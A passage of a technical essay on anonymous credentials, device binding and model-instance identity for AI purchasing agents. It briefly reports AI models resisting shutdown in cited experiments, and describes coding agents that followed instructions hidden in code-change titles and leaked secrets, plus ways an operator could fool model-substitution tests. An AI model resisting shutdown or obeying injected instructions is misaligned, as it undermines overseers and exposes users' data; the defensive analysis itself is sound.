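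The trace identifier could spoil this arrangement. If Lindemeer's agent uses a different pseudonym for each of ten suppliers but sends them all the same trace identifier, the suppliers can link its visits as easily as if it had shown its DID. Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise the danger and suggest using a separate identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it. That auditor would be able to follow the agent everywhere, like the monitor in the chemicals example, so the people behind the agents would need some say in choosing the auditor.

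## Who holds the key: copying, lending and hardware storage

Tracing an order to Lindemeer's credential proves little if someone else could have presented it. In the basic BBS scheme, anyone with a copy of the credential file can present it.

A thief only has to copy the 80-byte signature and the claims, perhaps a kilobyte in all. The supplier's challenge doesn't stop him, because he can compute a new proof for each one, as Lindemeer's wallet does.

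Kalos and Bernstein (2026) warn in *Blind BBS Signatures* that a leaked issuer database or a phishing attack could expose signatures in this way, and that long-lived credentials are especially at risk. Lindemeer probably wouldn't notice, because two BBS proofs from one credential look unrelated, and neither the suppliers nor the credential service could tell that a second party had started using it. With a stolen API key, the service can at least see one key in use from two places.

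### Adding a secret to the credential

The simplest remedy is to put the agent's DID in the credential. The supplier then asks for a signature from the matching private key as well as the BBS proof. A thief who has only the credential file fails this check. So does one who broke into the issuer's database, because the issuer never had that key. But the DID would let the ten suppliers link the agent's visits, so this method suits orders but not anonymous price requests.

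The issuer can avoid the problem by signing a secret without seeing it. Kalos and Bernstein use the same kind of blind signature as for pseudonyms. The wallet picks a secret number u and a random number b. It then sends the credential service the point C = uJ + bJ₀ and a proof that it knows both numbers, which together take up 144 bytes. The service adds C to the sum B before signing.

Without that proof, an applicant could change a claim before the service signs it. The spending limit is the fifth claim, so B contains the term m₅H₅. Lindemeer's wallet could add (m₅′ − m₅)H₅ to C, where m₅′ stands for a limit of €2,000,000. The two terms add up to m₅′H₅, and the service would sign the higher limit without noticing. The proof prevents this by showing that C contains only multiples of J and J₀.

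The two hidden numbers add 64 bytes to the proof for a price request. Nobody, including the credential service, can compute the proof without u.

AnonCreds, a credential system in use since 2017, binds credentials in much the same way but with a different signature scheme. The AnonCreds Working Group's *AnonCreds Specification* calls the hidden number a link secret. The holder uses the same link secret for every credential, so it can prove that several credentials belong together. Lindemeer could do this with its identity credential, de Wit's mandate and Norrvik's audit certificate. Its wallet would use the same mask k and the same response k + cu in all three proofs, which works only if the three hidden numbers are equal. Without this check, Lindemeer could present its own mandate with another company's audit.

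However, u is an ordinary number, and the wallet software has to read it to compute a proof. If the software keeps u in the same folder as the credential, a thief will copy both.

### Moving the key into a chip

A secure element is a chip, found in most phones, that creates a private key and signs with it but never releases it. The EU's digital identity wallet relies on such a key. According to *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025), the key belongs to a single device, nobody can extract or copy it, and the user has to authenticate to the device, for example with a fingerprint.

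A phone's chip can't take over u, because it would have to calculate on the curve BLS12-381. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) reports that secure elements support only ECDSA signatures on another curve, P-256. The wallet could attach an ECDSA signature to its BBS proof, but the supplier would need the chip's public key to check it, and that key would identify the device as surely as a DID.

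Bormann, in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (the JWP-BBS draft, first published in June 2026), has the issuer sign the chip's public key as part of the credential, so that the wallet can hide it like any other claim. The public key is a point with two coordinates, x and y, of up to 256 bits each. BBS numbers wrap around at a 255-bit prime, so a coordinate might not fit. Bormann splits each one into two halves of 128 bits:

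x = x₀ + 2¹²⁸x₁,

and likewise for y. The four halves become the first four messages in the credential, which gives Lindemeer's ten-claim credential 14 messages. A presentation then takes three steps:

1. The chip signs a text that includes the supplier's challenge and name.
2. The wallet computes the BBS proof. It includes a commitment to each of the four halves, which fixes the number without revealing it.
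3. The wallet proves that the committed numbers form a public key and that the chip's signature is valid under this key. It doesn't reveal the key.

A thief can't skip the device proof. The credential's header, which every supplier sees, marks the credential as device-bound, and suppliers must reject any presentation of a device-bound credential that lacks the proof.

Bormann's July revision still has a placeholder where the method for step 3 belongs. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*, propose one. They rewrite the ECDSA signature as a point R, which is new for every signature, and a number z. The signature is valid if

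zR = αG + Q,

where Q is the chip's public key and G is a fixed point. Anyone can compute the number α from R and the signed text. The wallet can reveal R because the chip won't use it again. It has to hide z along with Q, since anyone who knew z could compute Q = zR − αG.

The wallet therefore commits to the point Z = zR and proves two statements. The first is that Z = αG + Q, and the second is that the wallet knows z. To prove the second, the wallet picks a random number w and commits to the points wR and (w − z)R, which differ by Z. A hash then determines whether it must reveal w or w − z. Either number alone reveals nothing about z, but a wallet that can produce both must know z. A wallet that doesn't know z can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it gets caught half the time. The wallet repeats this for 128 rounds, which reduces the chance of cheating undetected to 1 in 2¹²⁸.

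The coordinates of a P-256 point wrap around at a different prime from BBS numbers, so equations about the coordinates don't carry over to BBS. Celi and colleagues first transfer the commitments to a third curve, Tom-256, whose numbers wrap around at the same prime as the coordinates. Cryptographers have studied this curve less than the other two, and the transfer lowers the security level from 128 bits to 112.

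The repetition makes the proof large. At an IETF meeting on 24 July, Celi and colleagues reported a size of 122 kilobytes, more than 200 times that of the BBS proof for the price request. The proof takes 290 milliseconds to compute on a new phone and 724 on an old one. A variant that uses Bulletproofs, a general-purpose proof system, shrinks the proof to 1.5 kilobytes but takes about 1.2 seconds on the old phone. Either delay would be acceptable for an agent that waits several seconds for its language model. The researchers have published working code, but their draft doesn't yet specify the exact inputs to each hash, so programs by different developers might reject each other's proofs.

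### The precedent in TPM chips

Chips that can help compute such proofs directly have existed for years. One is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most business laptops and many servers. In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. Lehmann's *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (2026) compares device-bound BBS credentials to the version of DAA that ISO standardized in 2013 and TPM 2.0 supports. That version uses a close relative of BBS+.

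DAA divides the work so that the chip has little to do. The chip holds the secret u, which the issuer has signed blindly. For each proof, the chip picks a mask k and sends the computer the point kJ. The computer adds this point to its own part of the calculation, hashes everything to get c, and sends c to the chip. The chip returns k + cu. The computer handles the rest of the proof, including the claims and the disguised signature, without access to u.

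The owner has to trust that the chip picks its masks at random. If the manufacturer could predict a mask k, it could subtract k from the response and divide by c to obtain u. It could then recognise the same chip in every presentation, and the owner could not detect this.

An agent on a server could in principle use a TPM like this, but TPM 2.0 does these calculations on older curves than the one in the current BBS draft. Lehmann also lists a simpler option, a chip that makes ordinary signatures on BLS12-381. She estimates that a complete proof would then take about 10 milliseconds and be about one kilobyte long, but no such hardware is available yet.

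### BBS and the EU wallet

Every EU member state must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The law requires techniques that keep a person's transactions unlinkable, which BBS was designed to do, but the first wallets use ECDSA. Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons. First, every scheme needs a finished standard, and official identity credentials may use only cryptography that the EU's cybersecurity agency has approved. Second, these credentials need a key in protected hardware, which in practice means ECDSA. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones*, also attribute the absence of anonymous credentials to the lack of device binding.

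The wallets get around the problem by using batches of single-use credentials, each with its own key. Issuers have to manage the batches, and wallets need many keys. Lehmann argues that this arrangement falls short of the law's requirements because the issuer can still recognise every credential.

As of July 2026, BBS with an ECDSA device proof and a zero-knowledge proof over ordinary ECDSA credentials were competing candidates for a second version of the wallet. The European standards body ETSI was working on both. The wallet's main technical framework has reached version 3.0, which focuses on test cases for checking finished wallets. According to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*, further updates will probably be mostly small. BBS therefore seems unlikely to reach the official wallets before their second version.

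This affects Lindemeer indirectly. A supplier has little reason to install software for device-bound BBS proofs if only a few purchasing agents use them, but much more reason if millions of people do. The wallet's design only partly suits agents, though, because it assumes that a person is present to unlock the key. Lindemeer's agent may request prices at night, and its staff don't want to touch a fingerprint sensor for each request.

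### How agents lose their keys

Most agents have no such protection, and thieves have taken advantage of this. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes five incidents from 2025 and 2026, nearly all involving coding agents or software developers' computers.

In the Nx incident of 2025, attackers published malicious versions of a software package. These collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and ran AI tools already installed there to search for more. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' package-publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of its victims' packages. In 2026, an attacker hid instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Several coding agents read the title, followed the instructions and leaked the secrets stored in their environment. Other attacks used specially written branch names to extract tokens.

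In the fifth incident, an agent read a malicious message that someone had posted in a public code repository, then copied the contents of private repositories into a public one. The agent used its own valid token, not a stolen key. Because that token covered every repository its user could open, a narrower permission would have helped, while better key storage would not.

Ganesan chose these cases to illustrate different ways of failing, so they don't show how common such failures are. The figures he cites from two security companies give a better idea. Astrix examined 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, through which agents reach their tools. It found that 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the same protocol,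 including 2,117 that were valid.

These were mostly tokens and API keys, not the private keys of verifiable credentials. But malware that searches a disk for tokens can also search it for private keys. In the Berlin experiment with language models, the agents' wallets kept their keys in the ordinary file system, where such malware would have found them.

### Keeping the key away from the model

Ganesan proposes giving agents something like passkeys, the login keys that phones and laptops keep in secure hardware. With a passkey, the browser checks which site the user is on and uses only the key for that site, so a fake site can't trick the user into logging in. Agents can't use passkeys as they are because each use requires a human gesture.

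In his design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator controls the keys and creates a different one for each service. The language model can request an action but cannot access the keys. When Lindemeer's agent tries to order valves, the software that runs the model reads the supplier's web address from the encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The authenticator checks that the agent may place this order there, then has the hardware sign the request. If a malicious web page sends the agent to a fake valve shop, the authenticator has no key for that address.

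Anna de Wit grants the agent's permissions by signing a mandate with a passkey on her phone. The mandate specifies which services the agent may use, what it may do, when the mandate expires and which actions need her approval each time. A passkey can only sign a challenge, so the authenticator uses the hash of the mandate as the challenge, which requires no changes to existing phones. If an order needs approval, her phone shows the details, and her signature covers only that order. This also works when the agent runs in a distant data centre.

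Services would learn how well the agent's key is protected from one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the agent's keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, without separate hardware, or in a cloud provider's login system |
| AL2 | In a security chip, while the agent itself runs unprotected |
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment, which also isolates the agent's program |

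A supplier could require AL2 for orders without understanding every manufacturer's chips. If Lindemeer moves the agent from a laptop to the cloud, the agent gets a new key and a mandate no wider than the old one, and the old key stays on the laptop. The authenticator also logs every request it signs or refuses. Each signed request contains the hash of the latest log entry, so every supplier has evidence that can reveal later changes to the log.

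Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and limited the damage in the other two. This assessment is theoretical, because he has not built a complete version. He has not measured speed or ease of use, and his security argument is informal. He also worries that people who receive too many approval requests will stop reading them.

The design is a poor match for anonymous price requests. Ganesan acknowledges that services could use hardware attestations to link an agent's visits and leaves anonymous credentials for future work. An agent's key also belongs to a human's account at each service, so de Wit would need accounts with all ten suppliers, as she would with OAuth. The authenticator is much better suited to services that Lindemeer already uses every day.

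### What the chip cannot see

On a laptop, the authenticator should sign only for agents it launched itself. It checks this by looking at which program started which. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature, so this is only a software check, and anyone with administrator rights can defeat it. He leaves such attackers out of his threat model.

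That is reasonable for protecting Lindemeer from thieves, but it doesn't protect the supplier from Lindemeer. The audit claim is valuable because Norrvik tested a particular agent, and Lindemeer has the best opportunity to replace that agent because it runs the agent on its own servers, with administrator rights. It could install a cheaper model in April, and the chip would keep signing, because it receives only a short piece of data that any program could have sent.

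The requests don't have to come from the same machine. Lindemeer could run fifty copies of its agent in several countries and have them send their challenges to one chip over the internet. If the chip took a tenth of a second per signature, it could produce 36,000 an hour, far more than fifty purchasing agents are likely to need. Every supplier would receive valid proof that a key in protected hardware had signed, even though the agents were running somewhere else.

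A hardware key is still worth having, because malware on Lindemeer's server can misuse it only until someone removes the malware, while a thief with a copied key can keep using it until the issuer revokes the credential. Hardware storage also helps the supplier in a dispute. Lindemeer can no longer claim that a stranger abroad must have had a copy of the file, and would have to explain how someone got access to its chip.

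### Lending a credential on purpose

Holders can also share their credentials willingly. Suppose a smaller Dutch pump maker doesn't want to pay for an audit, so it offers Lindemeer €200 a month to use Lindemeer's credential when asking for prices. A price request names the auditor but not the company, so suppliers would believe they were dealing with an audited agent. With basic BBS, Lindemeer could lend the credential just by emailing the file.

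Cryptographers have long tried to prevent people from sharing keys and credentials by making them give away something valuable at the same time. In 1996, Cynthia Dwork, Jeffrey Lotspiech and Moni Naor suggested building something sensitive, such as the customer's credit card number, into the key that unlocks paid content. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya applied the idea to anonymous credentials. In one version, sharing a credential also gives away a valuable key from outside the system, such as one that can sign contracts. In the other, sharing one credential means sharing them all.

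A link secret partly achieves the second version. If Lindemeer uses the same u for its audit certificate and de Wit's mandate, a borrower who has u needs only a copy of the mandate file to spend Lindemeer's money. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya removed the need for that copy by publishing the user's other secrets in encrypted form, so that a borrower who received one could decrypt the rest. Lindemeer would then risk orders of €20,000 by lending u for €200 a month.

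But Lindemeer can lend the credential without handing over the secret. The borrower forwards each supplier's challenge to Lindemeer, whose wallet computes the proof and sends it back. Including the supplier's name in the proof doesn't prevent this, because the borrower uses the proof with that supplier. Nor does a hardware key, because the chip can stay with Lindemeer. A person lending an identity wallet this way would have to unlock the phone for every request, but a server can answer thousands a day unattended.

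Pseudonyms deter lending better. If suppliers ask for one, Lindemeer and the borrower appear to each supplier as the same agent, so a borrower that reserves valves and never buys them would get Lindemeer blocked too. For orders, Lindemeer has to give its name and is liable for the bill, which makes lending to strangers unattractive even without cryptography.

All of these deterrents assume that the lender has something to lose by trusting the borrower, which isn't so inside one company. Norrvik tested Lindemeer's purchasing agent and has never examined its freight agent. Lindemeer controls the keys for both, so it can let the freight agent use the purchasing agent's audit certificate without giving away any secret.

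## What a model instance is, and why weights cannot identify it

Nothing in Norrvik's audit certificate ties it to the program that Norrvik tested, so Lindemeer can lend the certificate to its freight agent. To prevent this, Norrvik would have to specify which program it tested, but "Lindemeer's purchasing agent" can refer to at least five different things.

### Five things a credential could name

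Suppose the agent uses an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. This model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, so the file takes up 140 gigabytes. A credential for the agent could name:

- the weights, meaning the contents of that file
- the configured agent, which is the weights together with Lindemeer's standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools and its stored memory
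- the running process, a program on one particular server that has loaded the weights and is answering requests
- a single conversation, such as the negotiation over the 400 valves
- the delegated role, which is the job of buying parts for Lindemeer for up to €20,000 per order

Otsuka and colleagues draw the same distinctions, except that they don't include the conversation. They add that a role is different in kind from the rest, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each have one.

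In everyday use, nobody needs to separate these five. Four fairly ordinary events pull them apart:

| What the credential names | Lindemeer copies the weights to a second server | One process serves many customers | A conversation moves or forks | Lindemeer swaps the model but keeps the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Still one model | One for everybody | No change | A different model |
| Configured agent | Still one, if the settings match | One per customer | No change | A different agent |
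| Running process | Two processes | One for everybody | A different process after a move | Possibly the same process |
| Conversation | No change | One per conversation | One after a move, two after a fork | Philosophers disagree |
| Delegated role | Still one | One per customer | No change | No change |

Lindemeer might add a second server because it has more orders to place. Norrvik's test results apply to both servers as long as the settings match, so running a second process should not void the audit.

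If Lindemeer rents its model from a cloud service, the process that generates its orders may also be generating a competitor's at the same time. These services handle many customers' requests in one pass through the weights because reading the weights from memory takes much of the time. A credential for that process would therefore cover both companies. A reply belongs to Lindemeer only because the software gave the model Lindemeer's instructions and transcript.

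Conversations are easy to move because generating a reply doesn't change the weights. The software sends the transcript with each new message, so any server with the same weights can continue. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which successive parts of one conversation come from New York, Texas and California. It is just as easy to fork a conversation. Lindemeer can copy the transcript after the twelfth message, haggle over the price in one copy and accept it in the other. Both conversations start with the same twelve messages, and there is no more reason to call one the original than the other.

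A model swap isn't necessarily dishonest either. Some services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model within one conversation. Chalmers would say the user is still dealing with the same individual, which he calls a thread. *Where is the Mind?* argues instead that the individual is a "virtual instance" that can move between machines but ends when the model changes. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports experiments with six possible boundaries for an AI self, including the lineage of successive versions and the character a model displays.

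These philosophers want to know where a mind would be, if there is one. An issuer has an easier task because it can attach each claim to a different thing. The spending limit belongs to the role, and a price the supplier has quoted belongs to the conversation. The audit belongs to the configured agent, so it should lapse when Lindemeer changes the model, even if Chalmers is right that the conversation partner survives the change.

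Standards writers have run into the same ambiguity. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting, the groups responsible for OAuth and for workload identity (credentials for running programs) held a joint session. Flanagan reports that they discussed OAuth's client identifiers, and that the field has not always been precise about whether an identifier belongs to a piece of software or to one instance of it. If all copies share one client identifier, a supplier that blocks it to stop a misbehaving copy shuts out every customer who uses the software. Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that another agent has created, and thinks the answer will often be less than its full identity.

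Workload identity does distinguish processes. With SPIFFE, a thousand copies of one agent can each have their own short-lived certificate. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that this authenticates the container, not its contents, so Lindemeer could load a different model into a certified container.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as an agent's running software and model, together with its state, memory and history at a given moment. Read strictly, this would create a new instance with every word the model writes, since each word adds to the history. The framework avoids this by letting a long-lived agent keep its identifier while its core attributes and memory persist. A copy gets a new identifier with a link to its parent.

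For credentials, it is enough to define an instance as one running process with its weights, instructions, memory and keys, which remains the same instance as its memory grows. Two such processes are two instances even if every byte matches. Huang and colleagues want to give each instance its own identifier, but that requires whoever makes a copy to register it, and a dishonest operator would let both copies use the same key instead.

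### The copying argument

Could the supplier detect the second copy by asking it the right questions? A short argument shows that it could not:

1. An instance computes its answers from its stored state (weights, instructions, memory and keys), the messages it receives and perhaps some fresh random numbers.
2. Whoever controls the computer can copy the entire stored state.
3. The supplier sees only the messages that come back.
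4. Therefore, the supplier cannot tell the original from a copy.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose Lindemeer copies everything at noon. Call the stored state S, the supplier's messages q and the random numbers r. The original's answer is some function f(S, q, r). The copy runs the same function on the same S, and its random numbers come from the same distribution. For any test the supplier can devise,

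Pr(the original passes) = Pr(the copy passes).

If the original passes a test 99 times out of 100, so does the copy. A supplier that has to guess which one it is talking to will be right half the time, however many questions it asks.

The argument still holds when a language model's answers are random, because two answers from the same instance can differ as much as one answer from each of two copies. A difference between answers therefore doesn't show that they came from different instances.

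The two instances start to diverge after noon. If the supplier gives one of them a new order number at one o'clock, it can recognise that instance later by asking for the number. But the supplier may have given the number to the copy rather than the original, and Lindemeer can pass it to the other instance at any time.

At best, the supplier could use response times to estimate how far away the machine is, since signals take longer to travel from farther away. That would not distinguish the copy from the original if Lindemeer ran both in the same rack.

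Every solution has to make one of the premises false. The operator can't copy the entire state if it includes a key held in a chip that never releases it. The same is true, for a more fundamental reason, if the state includes an unknown quantum state, which physics forbids copying. The supplier can see more than the messages it receives if suppliers report use to a shared register, which will reveal two instances that both continue from the same point. All three methods add something to the model's answers, and asking the model better questions can't replace any of them.

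### Hashing the weights

The supplier might settle for knowing which model is answering. This wouldn't distinguish between two copies of the same model, but it could reveal that Lindemeer had replaced the audited model with a cheaper one.

Huang and colleagues propose including a hash of the model's parameters and its software version in the agent's DID document or credentials. They recommend the SHA-3 family of hash functions. One common version reduces the 140-gigabyte file to a 32-byte value, and changing a single weight produces a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to find another set of weights with the same hash.

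Otsuka and colleagues say that, under this design, any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. That would be true only if someone recalculated the hash from the weights in use. The supplier can't do this without access to Lindemeer's server, and Lindemeer could hash one file and run another.

The hash is also a poor indicator of whether the agent still behaves as it did in the audit. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, a common way to save memory, changes the hash but may hardly affect the answers. Rewriting the system prompt can make a cautious buying agent reckless without changing the hash.

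Some operators can't compute the hash because they don't have the weights. The prototype of *AgentDID*, for example, uses two of Alibaba's Qwen models through an online service, so the agent's operator would have to trust the provider to report the correct hash.

Even a reliable hash would be the same for everyone who downloaded the model. If a thousand companies run the same weights, a supplier that verified the hash would know only that it was dealing with one of them.

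### Recognising a model by its answers

A tester can examine what a model writes instead of inspecting its weights. Models differ in the phrases they use most, what they refuse to do and how they describe themselves. In 2024, Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese published LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a few chosen questions and identifies it from the replies. With eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy.

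An operator that recognises the questions can defeat this test. Lindemeer's software could forward them to the audited model and send everything else to the cheaper one. The questions therefore need to look like ordinary requests.

In the same year, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for substitutions. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the service is running something else. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released.

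This is good evidence that undisclosed changes are common, and the method could work for Norrvik. Norrvik has a copy of the weights and knows Lindemeer's system prompt, which the trusted copy would also need. It could pose as a supplier and test the agent at random times. The test is of little use to a real supplier because it usually has neither the weights nor the prompt, and a single valve order produces only a few messages.

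Lindemeer could also make detection harder by using the cheaper model only some of the time. If it sent a tenth of its messages to that model, the average difference would be a tenth as large, and Norrvik would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

More samples make these tests more accurate but don't help tell two copies of a model apart. Both copies produce answers from the same distribution, so even a perfect test would show a match.

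### The watermark check in *AgentDID*

In *AgentDID*, the issuer uses a watermark to check an agent's model before signing a credential. A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text. Only someone with a private value can embed this one, but anyone with the matching public value can detect it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and runs the detector on the reply. If the detector finds the watermark, the issuer accepts the agent's claim about its model.

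The check has three weaknesses. It takes place only when the issuer signs the credential, so Lindemeer can change models the next day. Lindemeer can also forward the prompt to a server that runs the right model. And the watermark depends on a private value used to generate the text, so it most directly identifies a service that has this value. A provider could use the same value for several models, and all copies it serves with that value would pass. Someone who downloaded the weights without the value would fail the check.

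*AgentDID* assumes in its security proof that the watermark is secure, and reports no detection results, only measurements of other parts of the system. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost 88 cents on the main Ethereum network. A full check between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, and that time barely changed when 50 pairs ran at once.

The full check also includes two tests of the agent's current state. One is a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash. Passing shows that the agent is online and can use its tools, but a cheaper model could pass too. The security proof defines readiness only by behaviour the verifier can observe, so a substitute that behaves correctly counts as ready.

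The other test checks whether the agent still has the conversation's history. The agent hashes the transcript and signs the result, and the verifier compares it with a hash of its own copy of the transcript. Hashing about 40 megabytes of text takes only milliseconds. But two forks both pass this test as long as neither has added anything to the transcript. A simple script that has the transcript and the key also passes.

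The security proof does not cover this possibility. According to the proof, an attacker can pass with the wrong context only by forging a signature or finding two transcripts with the same hash. But the threat model includes attackers who control the agent, and they can use the agent's key to sign the correct hash even if the model has lost the entire conversation.

### Proving the computation

A proof of inference lets the supplier check which model produced an answer instead of guessing from the text. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it computes a zero-knowledge proof that these weights produce this output from this input. If the proof covers the order itself, Lindemeer can't use the audited model for test questions and a cheaper one for orders.

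The proof could also cover the system prompt without revealing it. Norrvik would sign commitments to the weights and the prompt it tested, and the supplier could then verify that this combination produced the order. This method comes closer to what the audit claim requires than any other that uses only messages.

However, the proof is slow to produce, because a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word and the proof has to account for all of them. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove a complete inference for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, Lindemeer's model would need up to 80 minutes. Newer systems are probably faster, but even a few minutes would be too long for each message in a negotiation, although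 it might be acceptable for the final order.

Otsuka and colleagues mention a method called SVIP that needs less computation. To produce each word, a language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called hidden states. With SVIP, the service sends back a compressed version of these numbers with its answer, and the user checks whether they fit the promised model. In results its designers reported in 2024, a check took less than a hundredth of a second, missed fewer than 3% of model substitutions and raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of honest cases. These error rates are fine for monitoring a service over many requests, but too high for deciding a dispute over one order.

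The copying argument would still hold even if a proof took no time or computation to produce. The proof shows that certain weights turn a certain input into a certain output, which is true on every computer. An instance in Rotterdam and its copy in Singapore can therefore produce equally valid proofs.

### Does the ABCD framework solve the problem?

Ramil and colleagues claim to connect an agent's identity to the model it runs. Their ABCD framework has four layers: an algorithmic fingerprint (mainly a hash of the weights), a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity based on a DID, and delegation from a human owner.

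Their own definitions don't support their claim that the hash binds identity directly to code and removes the reliance on third parties. The agent's key pair is independent of the model, and they acknowledge that someone can create one without any fingerprint. They also acknowledge that nobody can recheck the hash while the agent is running, because the weights stay secret. In their main example, the agent puts its own hash on a blockchain, which prevents anyone from changing the record later but doesn't prevent the agent from recording the wrong hash.

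The behavioural layer is supposed to fill the gap by comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline. If a measured quantity differs from its baseline by more than a tolerance τ, the system raises an alarm. In an example with a trading agent, the usual response time is 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds therefore triggers the alarm.

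Their first theorem states that this check detects a model swap if the swap moves at least one quantity past its tolerance. They admit that the check would miss a stealthier swap, and suggest monitoring more quantities and setting the tolerances more carefully. But response time is weak evidence about the weights. A busy network can slow down an honest agent, and an operator with a faster, cheaper model can add a delay.

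Refusal rates are harder to fake but take longer to measure. Suppose the audited model refuses 3% of requests and its replacement refuses 4%. A monitor needs about 2,000 requests to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A trading platform might see that many in a day, but a valve supplier never will.

Under another theorem, an attacker has a negligible chance of passing as a registered agent. The proof depends on the attacker not having the agent's private key, but a complete copy of an instance includes that key. The formal definition of impersonation doesn't cover this case either, because it requires a valid signature under a different agent's identifier, and the copy signs under the original's own identifier. The framework also leaves out trusted hardware, the most practical way to stop copying, so that it can work on any machine.

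Ramil and colleagues recognise that agents built from the same release share a hash. They call the hash a partial identifier and rely on the DID to tell the agents apart. The DID can distinguish the agents of two honest operators who each generate their own key, but not fifty copies that one operator runs with the same key.

The delegation layer works better because it identifies the role. The agent trades through a blockchain wallet that checks the owner's permission, its time limits and any revocation before each trade. In the example, trades above $10,000 have to wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks, so an owner who reacts quickly can stop a suspicious trade. All copies of the agent have to use the same wallet, so one revocation stops them all, and nobody needs to know how many there are.

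### Counting agents in law

Courts may also have to decide how many agents were involved in an incident. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional case set in 2030. A household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet, and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something on the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The record lists a version of Claude that nobody admits to running, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

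Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals. They think the law will need thick identity because people can't supervise everything their agents do. The law would have to influence the agents directly, for example by taking away money or computing power that they need for their goals.

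Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate thick identity. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if both are satisfied whenever either succeeds, punishing one achieves little, and the law should treat them as a single agent. Two copies of a model could fit either description, and we can't tell which from the weights, because the copies' goals may also depend on their instructions and memories.

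Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research from July 2025 on whether models resist being shut down. Models that had already resisted did so more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. The conclusion may read too much into this result, since a change of wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons.

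In a Brazilian paternity dispute, a DNA test could not determine which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. A hash of the weights would leave a court with the same problem, but with perhaps thousands of model instances to choose between.

To avoid counting, Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that the owners would have to disclose their identities and publicly record any change of ownership.

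Each A-corp would have a private key, and an AI manager with this key could give other agents narrower permissions. In the proposal's example, one instance is allowed to inspect network settings, while another is allowed to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the permission, and wouldn't need to know whether two instances were the same agent. The law would assign responsibility according to who held which key. Lindemeer's purchasing agent does something similar when it issues a credential to its freight agent.

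The proposal handles thin identity well, but owners would normally risk only what they had invested. A supplier owed €18,000 might find that the A-corp has only €500. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable if a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud.

Arbel and colleagues' solution for thick identity is more speculative. They expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because other systems might waste the company's resources. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals. But they also say that nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and that behaviour can be misleading. An AI manager would have the same difficulty deciding which systems to trust.

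The A-corp also depends heavily on its keys. Any action that carries its digital certificate counts as the company's own, and the company can't argue that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority. Under this rule, a program with a copied owner key could sell everything the company owns, and the buyer could hold the company to the sale.

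## Attested hardware: tying a key to a running program

The copying argument assumes that the operator can copy everything an agent uses to produce its answers. A security chip keeps the key from being copied, but it signs for any program that sends it a request, so Lindemeer can leave the chip in place and replace the agent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the key and the program together. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including from anyone with administrator rights. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the program it is isolating.

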